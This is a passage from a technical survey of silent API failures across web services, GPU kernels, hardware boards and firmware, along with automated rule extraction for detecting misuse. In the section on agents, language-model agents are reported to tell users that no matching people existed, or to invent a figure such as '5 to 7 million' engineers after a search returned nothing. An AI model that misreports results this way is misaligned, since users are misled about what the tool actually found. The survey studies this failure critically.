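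Call A is necessary because the ordinary subset test can't detect a discarded filter. The service returns the unfiltered results, which pass the test because every set is a subset of itself. The researchers therefore have to establish first that a valid value changes the results. If A and C match, the parameter has no visible effect on that search, and they exclude it as inert. They also exclude a parameter if the service rejects the supposedly valid value, and an endpoint if its base call finds nothing. They make the base call twice because live data changes (one count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between two calls). They repeat every rejected request because one vendor used the same status code for a bad request as for too many requests.

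These controls excluded nearly half of the 135 parameters, leaving 71. Forty-two were inert, and the server rejected the "valid" value for the other 22. The server may always discard some of the inert parameters, even when the value is right, so the study probably undercounts silent drops.

This kind of test can't detect a fault that affects all the calls equally. Segura and colleagues planted 317 artificial faults in four APIs written by students, and their tests caught 302. Of the 15 they missed, seven made the API return either nothing or everything, whatever the request. Writing the relations also takes some work. *ARMeta*, the system in *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026), uses a group of language-model agents to write them. It produced runnable tests for two real APIs, though many REST API tests end in a crash or a mismatch with the documentation before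 producing two results to compare.

### Results from live services

Li and colleagues scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The servers handled 47 of them correctly despite the alteration. Another 111 broke a machine-checkable condition, and the servers returned an error for all of them. The remaining 61 broke a condition stated only in prose, and 44 of those (72 percent) failed silently.

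The set-up almost guaranteed the perfect score for machine-checkable conditions. Every call went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through a single gateway and checks requests against the published schema. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached the vendor. Li and colleagues attribute their result to this, because a validator can enforce only what the schema contains. Their explanation is reasonable, but the set-up provides almost no evidence about how the vendors' own servers would treat a value outside a published enumeration. Putting a condition in the schema helps only if the model reads it or something checks requests against it.

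They also conclude that the form of a condition, not the identity of the vendor, predicts whether a service fails silently. One vendor's results support this, with silent failures in all 12 cases for prose-only conditions and errors in all 12 for machine-checkable ones. But vendors differ in how they treat prose-only conditions. In the paper's breakdown by vendor, all the honest errors for such conditions came from four companies, while three others failed silently every time, 35 times in all. Some companies evidently check values that their schemas don't list. (The breakdown's total of 64 silent failures in 82 cases may include calls that the main analysis left out.)

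The error messages also differed in usefulness. All 113 gateway rejections included the faulty parameter and its legal values, which is enough for an agent to correct the call. The 14 vendor rejections contained only the text "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

All four authors list Monid as an affiliation, and the paper discloses that the company operates the gateway. Monid could therefore benefit from a finding that validation at a gateway prevents silent failures. But the researchers released their code and an identifier for every call, so others can check individual results. They also audited a public collection of API descriptions unrelated to Monid.

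That audit covered 721,320 parameters in 2,501 OpenAPI documents. Only 7.5 percent of the parameters had an enumeration, and 15.2 percent had a machine-checkable constraint of any kind. In 40.1 percent of the documents, at least one description contained a condition that was missing from the schema.

The other 84.8 percent of parameters are not necessarily a source of silent errors. A search by surname, for instance, needs no list of permitted surnames. The audit found that 0.3 percent of parameters had permitted values described only in prose, 1.6 percent had a format described only in prose, and 0.5 percent had a numerical limit described only in prose. The documents average almost 290 parameters each, so even these low rates leave many documents with at least one gap. The true rates are probably higher, because the search for such descriptions was conservative and could not find conditions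 that nobody wrote down.

Of the parameters available through Monid, 2.4 percent had their allowed values listed only in the prose description, eight times the share in the public collection. Li and colleagues suggest that software generates many public schemas from source code and copies the enumerations too, whereas people write descriptions for agents by hand. If they are right, agents encounter this problem more often than the public collection suggests.

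### What agents told their users

The researchers then gave ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies, to 12 language models from eight families. The main experiment used three parameters from one vendor. None had an enumeration, but the descriptions of two listed every accepted value. With those two, the models' calls failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. For example, when asked for people with a "verified" email address, the models chose the service's term, `valid`, all 23 times.

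The description of the third parameter, `department`, gave one of the 18 accepted terms as an example. The models failed on all 88 attempts. When the researchers put the accepted terms in an enumeration and changed nothing else, the models failed on none of 89 attempts.

In another experiment, the models received the service's response, could make more calls over up to four turns, and then answered the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. In 11 of these (12 percent), the model had tried other values, but none worked. One model tried "information security", "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. Another removed the filter, got a result of 42,619,384 people, and went back to guessing values.

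In 41 percent of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28 percent it did so without qualification. In 12 percent it made up a number. In one run, the model answered that 5 to 7 million people work in engineering roles at US companies, although the service had returned nothing. In control runs, where the search term was in the vocabulary, the models did not claim that no such people existed.

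Most answers included some caution, which the researchers say they had not expected. The study counts a failure as detected only if the model retried. One of Anthropic's models reported zero engineers but added that the department filter "might need to be different". This diagnosis was correct and the user could have acted on it, but it doesn't count towards the 12 percent.

Li and colleagues advise agents to repeat an empty search without the filter. This is easy, but it can't distinguish a wrong filter value from a true absence, since both give no results with the filter and many without it. A better test would be to try another value that is known to work, as the probe does with call A. An agent whose only guidance is "e.g. 'executive'" can at least try `executive`. If that works, the agent knows the filter is active, though not which value the service uses for engineers.

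### Strict and lenient servers

Silently accepting faulty input was once recommended practice. The designers of the early internet followed the robustness principle, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". One official version included the instruction to discard faulty input silently when in doubt. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, published by the Internet Architecture Board, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that tolerating unexpected input is no longer the best practice in every situation. If nobody reports an error, it can spread until all new software has to accommodate it, much as glibc had to accommodate overlapping copies.

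API designers call it strict handling when a server returns an error for an unknown parameter, and lenient handling when the server ignores it. OpenDev's *Add guideline for invalid query parameters* requires strict handling in the cloud software OpenStack. It gives the example of a user who types `?nmae=foo` instead of `?name=foo`. A lenient server would ignore the misspelled parameter and return every item, so the guideline tells servers to return an error.

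FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, generally recommends that servers ignore parameters they don't recognise, partly because software between the client and the server may add some of its own. The server must list the parameters it used, and the client must check that list. A client can also ask for strict handling through an option that *HTTP Prefer* (Snell, 2014) defines for web requests in general, but the server may ignore it.

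FHIR implementers disagree about the lenient default. In FHIR Chat's *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), Lloyd McKenzie defended it as more efficient, because the client can filter the results itself instead of reformulating the query. Paul Church answered that most developers found it "confusing and frustrating", and that Google had therefore added a setting to its FHIR product to make strict handling the default.

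FHIR's list of used parameters would reveal a silent drop, such as the discarded company size. It would not reveal the problem with `vice_president`, because the server used that parameter and found no match. Under the standard, servers return an empty result for an unknown code and may add a warning. Strict handling in FHIR doesn't change this, since it applies to unknown parameters, not unknown values.

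### Schema or a better model

According to Li and colleagues, the remedy is "one line of schema rather than a better model". The drop from 88 failures to none is strong evidence that listing the allowed values in the schema works, and it did so for every model that made enough calls to assess. But all 88 failures involved one parameter of one service and a few similar tasks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other vendors, none of the 355 calls returned an empty result without an error.

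The reason seems to be that the models could guess or read an acceptable value. One service had a language parameter with no documented values, but every model used standard codes such as `en` and `fr`, which it had no doubt seen many times in training. The other service sold cars and described a parameter as "Vehicle condition: used or new". The parameter also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars, which the description didn't mention. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` all 23 times and got a list of ordinary used cars.

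Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their probe can't detect it, because `used` is a valid value and the service handles it correctly. Only someone who knows what the user asked for can see the mistake. Adding the full vocabulary to the schema also reduced these errors, from 23 in 179 calls to none in 176.

An enumeration can also cause a semantic downgrade. The list of departments that the researchers recovered has no entry for engineering, so a model searching for engineers must choose a value like `it` or `product`, and the call will still return rows. The 0 of 89 result means that the calls no longer failed silently in the way the study measured, but it doesn't establish that the people in the results were engineers.

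The study does not rule out that a better model would help. The paper argues that trying synonyms cannot succeed with a vocabulary the model has never seen, but the researchers recovered the 18 department names by trying terms on the live service. An agent that had enough calls and suspected a problem could do the same. The models in the study had only four turns, and all model use in the project cost US$1.89, so the results give little evidence of what an expensive agent would do in an hour. Still, an enumeration takes the publisher almost no effort and spares every agent that search.

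Some conditions are harder to put into a schema. *RESTest* (Martin-Lopez, Segura and Ruiz-Cortés) noted that the API description languages of the time could not formally express dependencies between parameters, such as a search radius that is valid only together with a location. A request can also satisfy the schema but be useless for the task. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same information about its tools either as prose or as a schema. The schema reduced malformed calls but not pointless ones, and the model completed none of its tasks with either format. The model had only half a billion parameters, so its failure to complete any task is not evidence of how current agents would perform.

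Fan, Wang and colleagues provide more serious evidence that the model matters in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (October 2026). They examined 575 agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one. In a skill for drawing charts, for instance, the documentation required the program to sort the data first, but the example script did not sort it.

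To measure the harm from such flaws, the researchers built 49 tasks around them and had three models attempt each task with the original skill and with a repaired one. In 97 of 441 pairs of runs (22 percent), the flaw caused a failure that the repair prevented. In another 155 pairs (35 percent), the model ran into the flaw but still passed the relevant checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because of the flaw in 30 percent of its runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in only 12 percent, although both almost always read the skill. The repair raised Haiku's average score from 0.741 to 0.877 but DeepSeek's only from 0.870 to 0.893.

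Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the flaws, so an inconsistency picked at random would probably cause harm less often than they found. A figure like the 40.1 percent of API documents that state a condition only in prose is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents go wrong.

But unlike a caller of a web service, an agent using a skill can open the script, compare it with the documentation, run it and look at the output. The models recovered in 13 of 18 runs where the documentation and the code contradicted each other. They did worse when the documentation described something that the code didn't do, which accounted for 41 of the 97 failures. Callers of the people-search service had even less to work with, since they couldn't read its code and its description was accurate but incomplete.

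## Hardware interfaces: GPU kernels, boards and firmware

Hardware may not return a response that an agent can check, as a web service does. If a program writes to a part of a chip that is switched off, the write may have no effect. A board connected to the wrong voltage may burn out without the program receiving an exception.

Manufacturers publish these conditions in datasheets, which no compiler reads and which can run to hundreds of pages. The conditions differ between devices, even those from the same manufacturer, so a violation that is harmless on the developer's board can corrupt data or damage a component on someone else's.

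### A race between GPU threads

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of small computations at once, each in its own thread. Every thread runs the same function, called a kernel, but has its own number, which it uses to pick the data it works on. Threads are grouped into blocks, usually of 128 to 1,024 threads (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026, *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*). All threads can use the GPU's large global memory, and each block also has a small, fast shared memory. Within a block, a programmer can place a barrier, where every thread waits until the others arrive.

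A kernel must not contain a data race, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWright*, present a racing kernel that GPT-4.1 wrote to compute the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), for each number in an array. Each thread handles four numbers, so up to three are left over if the array's length N is not a multiple of 4. The first thread of each block deals with these. In simplified form:

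```
N4 = N rounded down to a multiple of 4
if (this is thread 0 of its block)
    for (tail = N4 + block_number * threads_per_block; tail < N; ++tail)
        y[tail] = sigmoid(x[tail])
```

Suppose the array has 4,099 numbers. The leftovers are at positions 4096, 4097 and 4098, and the blocks write to them as follows:

| Threads per block | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4096, 4097, 4098 | 4097, 4098 | 4098 |
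| 2 | 4096, 4097, 4098 | 4098 | none |
| 256 | 4096, 4097, 4098 | none | none |

In the first row, three blocks write to position 4098 in no fixed order. The kernel compiled and passed several rounds of unit tests. NVIDIA's race detector, racecheck, did not report the fault.

Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a tool that watches a program run can miss the race if N is a multiple of 4. But racecheck would probably miss it for any N, because the array y is in global memory and the manual for NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer*, which includes racecheck, describes racecheck as a detector of hazards in shared memory.

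The race is also unlikely to cause errors. Blocks collide only if there are more leftover elements than threads in a block, which requires one or two threads per block, and few programmers would choose so few. Even then, all the colliding threads compute the same value from the same input, so the output is correct and no test of the output could fail. The output could be wrong if a caller used the same array for x and y, because one thread might then apply the function to another's result.

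Other races do change the output. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) describes an AI-optimised kernel in which one block can clear an entry in global memory before another block has read it. Compute Sanitizer does not report that race either.

### Reads past the end of an array

Another Compute Sanitizer tool, memcheck, looks for accesses outside the memory that a program has reserved. According to NVIDIA, it can "precisely" detect them in global, local and shared memory. Driscoll and colleagues found an exception while checking a kernel that a language model had written for convolution, an operation common in image processing. The relevant code looks like this:

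```
__shared__ int A[48];
v = A[tid];               // 64 threads read, but A has only 48 elements
if (tid < 48) { use v }
```

Threads 48 to 63 read past the end of A. On the three generations of NVIDIA GPU tested, these reads returned zeros, the program did not crash, and Compute Sanitizer gave no warning. The output was correct because those threads never used the values they read. Moving the read inside the `if` prevents the out-of-bounds reads. The change makes no difference on current GPUs but protects the program if a future GPU is less tolerant of such reads.

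Compute Sanitizer probably misses accesses that run from one shared-memory array into another because it checks where a block's shared memory ends but not where each array inside it ends. In 12 shared-memory tests in *CuFuzz* (2026), it caught only the accesses that went beyond the shared memory as a whole. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) explains that programmers often reserve one piece of shared memory and divide it into several arrays, partly because CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, allows only one reservation per block when the size isn't known in advance. An access that runs from one array into the next is then still inside the reserved memory. If the thread uses what it reads there, the program continues with another array's data.

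GPU contracts can also change while the code stays the same. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial on fast summation presents seven versions of a kernel. The last three rely on the 32 threads in a warp staying in step without a barrier. NVIDIA later withdrew that behaviour, and Driscoll and colleagues found data races in all three. Models have very likely seen the tutorial in training, so they could reproduce code that was correct when it was written.

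### Random inputs of a single size

GPU benchmarks usually test a kernel by comparing its output with that of a trusted program. The two outputs are rarely identical, because an optimised kernel adds numbers in a different order and therefore rounds differently. A common test, `allclose` from the machine-learning library PyTorch, accepts a value x in place of the reference value y if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

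where atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances that the tester has chosen. KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written kernels, applies this test to five random inputs, all with the same dimensions, or shape.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) argues that the benchmark's test on five random inputs is a weak oracle. The inputs all have the same length, so the kernel divides them among its threads in the same way each time. If that length is 256, it may divide evenly, and the code that handles leftover elements would never run. The benchmark also fixes the number type, so it can miss a kernel that works with 32-bit numbers but overflows with 16-bit ones. A loose tolerance can also hide an error in the formula.

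A faulty softmax kernel can return correct results for some input shapes and wrong results for others. Softmax turns a row of numbers into proportions that add up to 1 by dividing each eˣ by the sum of all of them. GPU kernels often pad the row to a convenient length, and the padding should be −∞, which adds nothing to the sum because e^(−∞) is 0. The faulty kernel pads with 0, so each padded entry adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum. For a row of three zeros padded to four, it returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers needs no padding, so the result is correct.

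Sarkar's alternative is a form of fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Each kernel comes with a description of how its inputs' dimensions are related. In matrix multiplication, for instance, the first matrix must have as many columns as the second has rows. The fuzzer picks sizes that satisfy these relations, mixing ordinary ones such as 256 with awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. It runs 30 cases with 32-bit numbers and 30 with 16-bit numbers, and compares the results with a 64-bit calculation. The allowed error depends on the operation and the number type.

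This method caught all 9 faulty kernels in a collection of 24 and passed all 15 sound ones. The softmax fault appeared in 13 of 30 random cases. It appeared in none of 10 cases when the fuzzer used only regular sizes, and in 6 of 10 when it used only awkward sizes. After adding one more faulty kernel and one more sound one, Sarkar repeated the test on five types of GPU and got the same verdicts on each. That agreement is unsurprising because the faults are arithmetic or indexing errors, whereas a race condition could behave differently on each GPU.

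Sarkar planted the faults, modelling them on mistakes that earlier work had documented in AI-written kernels. The study therefore shows that the method can catch such mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often models make them. Parts of its account of the fixed-shape test are also hard to accept. One planted fault omits a factor of 0.5, which doubles the output of GELU, another common function, yet the fixed-shape test reportedly passed it. Sarkar blames a loose tolerance, but a tolerance meant for rounding errors should reject doubled values at any input size. The softmax fault is better evidence, because the faulty kernel does give the right answer at regular sizes.

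### Nine volts on two Arduinos

Arduino makes small circuit boards for controlling sensors, lights and motors. Its Due board accepts 6 to 16 volts on the power pin, VIN, but the same pin on its MKR WiFi 1010 accepts at most 5.5 volts. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *BoardSafety*, gave the language model Gemma-3-12B both boards' limits and asked about a 9-volt supply. It called both connections safe, although 9 volts exceeds the MKR's limit.

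The researchers collected 490 documented constraints for 53 boards from five manufacturers and wrote 298 scenarios based on them. Each scenario describes a board and a proposed operation, and the model has to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information". A program determined the right answers by comparing the values in the scenario with the documented limit. Some scenarios come in pairs that differ only in the board. In others, the value is 5 percent above or below the limit, or is missing.

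Gemma-3-12B had the highest accuracy, 69.1 percent, when its prompt included the board's rules and instructions to reason in four steps. Answering "unsafe" every time would score 48.3 percent, and only four of the 24 combinations of model and prompt were clearly better than that. Including the rules raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. With both the rules and the four steps, the models approved 24.7 percent of unsafe operations, compared with 66.3 percent when they had neither. But they also rejected 48.2 percent of safe operations, up from 35.4 percent.

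The models rarely identified scenarios that lacked the information they needed. Gemma-3-12B identified 8 of the 41 such cases, and two other models identified none. Someone planning to connect a board is quite likely to leave out the supply voltage, in which case asking for it is better than giving a confident answer.

These results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The study tested six open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters, which judged written descriptions and wrote no code. To find faulty scenarios, Yang and colleagues also had the much larger GPT-5.6 label 220 of them, and it agreed with the derived answer on 209, or 95 percent. This check was not meant to measure GPT-5.6, but it suggests that a larger model would score far higher than Gemma.

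### Comparing datasheets

Components that are each within their own limits can still fail when combined in a circuit. One chip may send signals at 5 volts to another that tolerates only 3.3 volts, or the sensors together may draw more power than the regulator can supply. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) presents DEVICES, a system designed to find such conflicts before anyone draws a circuit diagram.

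The user supplies the datasheets and describes in plain language how the components connect. DEVICES breaks the design into groups of components that share a power supply, a data connection or an environment. For each group, it looks up written criteria that list the properties to compare and the rule to apply, then retrieves only those properties. A language model then writes a short Python program to make the comparison instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

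DEVICES correctly evaluated 97.5 percent of the constraints on seven designs with 34 datasheets totalling 1,210 pages. A model given the whole datasheets and a simple request scored 14.9 percent, which rose to 62.7 percent when the criteria were added to its prompt. An evaluation counted as correct only if it used the right property and procedure and reached the right conclusion. The 14.9 percent is therefore partly a result of the scoring, since the simple request did not specify which constraints to cover.

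The 62.7 percent is the more useful comparison, because that model had the same criteria as DEVICES and still went wrong on more than a third of the constraints. In one case it combined the current rating of a chip's 5-volt-tolerant pins with the voltage levels of its 3.3-volt pins. Both numbers were in the datasheet but applied to different pins. DEVICES reads only text, so it can't handle a component such as a switching regulator, whose efficiency usually appears in a graph. Seven designs are also too few to judge how well the criteria cover circuits in general.

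### Switching on a peripheral's clock

Firmware is software that runs directly on a device's chip. The chip is often a microcontroller, which combines a processor and memory with peripherals such as timers and serial ports. The processor controls a peripheral through registers, small storage cells that have addresses like ordinary memory. In C, setting a serial port's speed therefore looks like assigning a value to a variable.

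But a peripheral's registers work only while it receives a clock signal, the regular pulse that drives a digital circuit. Many microcontrollers leave these clocks off by default to save power, as the debugger manufacturer Lauterbach explains in *Why do I get an error when trying to read a peripheral register?* The program must therefore switch on the clock before it touches the registers:

```
clock_control.serial_port = ON
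(dummy read, to allow for the delay)
serial_port.speed = 115200
```

Without the first line, the third still compiles because it is a valid assignment to a valid address. The effect at run time depends on the chip. In the forum thread *cannot access memory of peripherals*, MBos.1 (2020) described writing the value `0xFEEDFACE` to a peripheral address on an STM32 microcontroller and reading back zero. Another user advised enabling the required clocks. On other processors, the same mistake causes more noticeable failures, such as a bus error or a stalled bus that blocks further memory access.

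The second line is easier to forget. MCD Application Team's *stm32f4xx_ll_bus.h*, part of the driver code for a related family of STM32 chips, warns of a delay between enabling a peripheral's clock and the peripheral being ready. Its clock-enable functions include a dummy read to allow for this. An agent that calls one of these functions follows the rule even if it doesn't know it, but one that sets the clock bit directly has to add the read itself.

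This is a call-order rule, and the line that breaks it doesn't show whether the clock is on. If a bootloader or another driver has already switched on the clock, firmware that omits the step works normally until someone removes that other code.

Direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read main memory without going through the processor, has rules of the same kind. If the newest data is still in the processor's cache, the device may read an old version. On many computers the hardware prevents this. Bottomley's *Dynamic DMA mapping using the generic device* describes extra calls that Linux drivers need on machines where it doesn't, which are "usually only legacy platforms". Tests on other machines won't catch a driver that omits these calls. A note on a change to Linux's *DMA API* documentation mentions a similar condition, that the processor's write buffers be flushed. Few drivers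 needed to worry about this, but it mattered on one particular chip.

### Firmware on simulated and real boards

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced EmbedBench, a set of 126 tasks with simple components such as buttons, lights and motors. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote correct code for 55.6 percent of them when given the circuit diagram. When models had to port a working Arduino program and its circuit to the ESP32 chip and its ESP-IDF framework, the best score was 29.4 percent. These models are now old, and the programs ran in an online simulator, not on real devices. The tests had to hold each state for two seconds to allow for network delays, so they could not detect short timing errors.

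*Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated firmware on real hardware. Its benchmark, IoT-SkillsBench, has 42 tasks for each of three combinations of board and programming framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the firmware in a single pass, without seeing compiler errors or test results. A person compiled each program, loaded it onto the board and watched what it did, which took about 100 hours in total. The model had either no extra guidance, skills that a language model had written from memory, or skills written by human experts. The table gives the results of the first attempts at all 126 tasks.

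| Guidance | Failed to compile or load | Ran but misbehaved | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 28 | 87 |
| Model-written skills | 7 | 35 | 84 |
| Expert-written skills | 0 | 6 | 120 |

Without guidance, 28 of the 115 programs that compiled and loaded (24 percent) behaved incorrectly on the board. Some of these hung or restarted, so not all the failures were silent. The failure rate depended heavily on the framework. Only 2 of the 39 programs that loaded with Arduino, which is popular with beginners and has many examples online, behaved incorrectly. Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, has far fewer examples, and 15 of its 39 programs failed this way.

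The model-written skills reduced compilation failures but increased misbehaviour, which suggests that they repeated the model's wrong assumptions about the hardware. The experts' skills worked much better, but the experts had seen the model's failed programs for the same tasks before writing them, so these skills may help less with new tasks. The best of five attempts with the experts' skills failed on only two tasks. One used a 5-volt clock module that was unstable on a 3.3-volt board, which no firmware could fix. The other used a rotary knob, and manufacturers don't agree on which direction counts as clockwise.

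Software conditions also get lost when firmware moves between operating systems. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on translating programs between operating systems for small devices. Translations from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread passed only 17 percent of the tests on average. Common errors included misreading a parameter and dropping a condition that the original code left implicit, so the translated programs looked reasonable but behaved wrongly on the new system.

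### A sensor that always reads zero

Agents in real projects can usually run their code and revise it. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps with firmware. Its virtual test bench runs the same compiled program as a physical board and simulates 41 sensors, displays and other components. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted 598 tasks under three conditions.

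With only a compiler for feedback, the agents produced firmware that compiled in 99.7 percent of runs, but 19.9 percent of those programs failed the hidden hardware tests. The failure rate ranged from 6.7 to 39 percent across models. Letting the agents run the firmware and read its printed output raised the overall pass rate only from 79.9 to 80.8 percent. When they could also change sensor values, press buttons and inspect the components, the pass rate rose to 89.1 percent.

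The printed output helped so little because an idle sensor can make faulty code look correct. In one task, the firmware had to switch a sensor between measuring ultraviolet and ordinary light every second. The agent set the wrong bit in a control register, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The program printed an ultraviolet reading of 0, as one would expect indoors, and the agent accepted it. Once the agent could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500, it saw that the reading was still 0, found the wrong bit and corrected it.

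Agents with access to the test bench still failed some tasks. In 43 percent of the 501 remaining failures the researchers analysed, the agent overlooked evidence of the fault in its own test output. In another 35 percent, the agent had tried only normal inputs. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, passing 98.2 percent of the tasks, but the researchers had also used it to build the simulated components and write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

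To check whether the simulation was realistic, Zhao and colleagues loaded 60 of the programs onto physical boards, 30 that had passed and 30 that had failed. The outcome was the same for 59. The exception was a program by GPT-6 Luna for the HMC5883L, an electronic compass that measures the magnetic field along three axes. According to its datasheet, the chip locks its output registers until the program has read all three axes. The firmware read only two, since a compass heading doesn't need the third. In the simulator, which follows the datasheet, the heading froze at its first value.

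The program worked on the physical board because the compass chip there was a compatible clone that doesn't enforce the lock. The violation caused no failure, just as Adobe's overlapping copy caused none on the older C library. A developer who tested only on that board would have approved the firmware, and it would have failed on a board with the original chip. The simulator caught the mistake because someone had included the datasheet's rule in its model of the compass.

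## Turning documentation into rules a machine can check

Every detector of API misuse needs a statement of what callers must do. This statement can be an entry in a static checker's list, an assertion in a test or a theorem for a prover, but a person or a program has to write it first. The detector will not check any condition the statement leaves out.

### Where the rules come from

Experts can write rules by hand. Security researchers drew up the list of 13 kinds of misuse that Lu and colleagues looked for in Java programs, and a proposal for Rust would have library authors mark conditions with machine-readable "safety tags". Hand-written rules are usually precise, but writing them for a large library takes a lot of work. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, has more than 5,000 functions.

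A tool can also mine rules from code that calls the library, assuming that most callers use it correctly. If 95 of 100 programs check a function's return value, the tool reports the other five. This fails when most callers make the same mistake, and it can't work if there is only one call.

Documentation is the obvious place to find API conditions that are stated only in prose. Early tools such as iComment and Jdoctor matched fixed patterns in code comments. Advance, a 2020 tool, looked for strongly worded sentences, so it missed rules stated mildly. Language models can handle much freer wording.

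Finally, a tool can derive rules from the library's source code, which shows what a function does with its arguments. But the current implementation may handle calls that the API contract doesn't allow. A tool that derived its rules from glibc's old forward-copying `memcpy` would have wrongly allowed copying data to a lower, overlapping address.

### From a sentence to a test

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, discuss a Python function that returns the largest prime factor of a number n. Its author assumes that n is an integer greater than 1 and not a prime. As a logical condition on the argument, this becomes:

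n ∈ ℤ and n > 1 and there is a d with 1 < d < n that divides n

The condition translates directly into an executable check, which can run before each call:

```
assert isinstance(n, int) and n > 1
assert any(n % d == 0 for d in range(2, n))
```

The last step is to break the condition on purpose and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose the function looks like this:

```
def largest_prime_factor(n):
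    largest = 1
    for d in range(2, n):        # tries 2, 3, ..., n - 1
        if n % d == 0 and is_prime(d):
            largest = d
    return largest
```

For n = 15, the function correctly returns 5. The condition matters because for n = 7, which violates it, the loop stops at 6 without finding a factor and the function wrongly returns 1.

If the programmer had written `range(2, n + 1)`, the same call would have returned 7, the correct answer, and the rule about primes would have seemed unnecessary. Such a test can therefore confirm a rule but can't refute one, because the next version of the function may not tolerate the same input. The test also needs an oracle, because the function as written returns 1 without any error, and somebody has to know that 1 is not a prime factor of 7.

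### GPTAid: proposing rules and running code that breaks them

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating API Parameter Security Rules with LLM for API Misuse Detection*, automated most of this process for C libraries. Their system, GPTAid, starts from the library's source code and looks for rules about parameters, such as "must not be NULL" (a pointer to nothing) or "must not be freed before the call". It uses GPT-3.5 and works as follows:

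1. The model reads a function's source code and proposes rules for one parameter at a time, each with a snippet of code that breaks the rule.
2. It writes a correct program that calls the function. If the program doesn't compile or run, the model sees the error and tries again, up to ten times.
3. For each proposed rule, it alters the correct program so that it breaks the rule. GPTAid checks that the alteration affects the right parameter and comes at the right point, before or after the call.
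4. GPTAid runs the altered program under AddressSanitizer and Valgrind, which report memory errors. If they report nothing, it discards the rule.
5. It groups the altered programs that caused the same error. The model works out which change they have in common and writes a more precise rule.
6. GPTAid turns common types of rule into queries for CodeQL, a static analysis tool, which searches applications for violations.

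An error in step 4 confirms a rule only if the violation caused it. One proposed rule was that the third argument of `sqlite3_bind_blob64`, a database function, must not be NULL. The altered program crashed in `strlen`, which received the same pointer on the same line. GPTAid uses the error trace to identify which function failed, so it did not count this crash as confirmation.

Step 5 is necessary because the first version of a rule is often too vague to check. For a function that parses XML from a block of memory, the model's first rule was that the size should not exceed "the maximum allowed size". The altered program passed the largest possible integer as the size, and the sanitizer reported an error. The model then compared the two programs and produced a rule that relates the size to the block itself, which a tool can check.

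Liu and colleagues tested GPTAid on 200 functions from eight libraries, for which they had listed 404 correct rules by hand.

| Stage | Rules | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's proposals | 2,858 | 341 | 12% |
| After running the altered programs | 358 | 284 | 79% |
| After making the rules precise | 311 | 287 | 92% |

Running the programs eliminated 97 percent of the wrong rules, but also about a sixth of the correct ones. The final recall was 71 percent. GPT-4, given only the same first prompt, reached a precision of 21 percent. *DAInfer+* (2026) reports that ChatGPT read the documentation of one Android class and proposed nine rules about which calls can refer to the same object, all of them wrong. Current models would presumably do better, but these results are a good reason to check a model's rules before using them.

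In a larger run, GPTAid produced 579 rules for 431 functions, and 61.3 percent of them had no description in the documentation. A method that used only documentation could have found at most 38.7 percent of these rules. When the researchers reported the undocumented rules, the libraries' developers confirmed 76 of them, and some said they had left such rules out because they were common sense. Documentation can also be misleading. OpenSSL's example code for `EVP_DigestInit_ex` omitted a check for NULL, and a coding agent that follows the example will omit it too. Applications misused that function more than any other in the study.

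With GPTAid's rules, CodeQL found 210 previously unknown violations in 47 applications, and the applications' developers confirmed 150.

GPTAid can confirm a rule only if breaking it causes an error that its tools detect, so the 61.3 percent figure applies only to such rules. Liu and colleagues report that 94 percent of known misuses cause such errors, but they took those misuses from earlier bug-finding studies, which had mostly looked for crashes and memory errors. GPTAid would reject a rule requiring 100,000 rounds of computation to turn a password into a key, because a program that uses 100 rounds runs normally. It also missed 58 violations that Advance's documentation-based rules could catch, because its tools detected no error when the programs ran. Documentation has gaps, but it is often the better source for rules that can be broken without a visible error.

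### Why a postcondition needs a precondition

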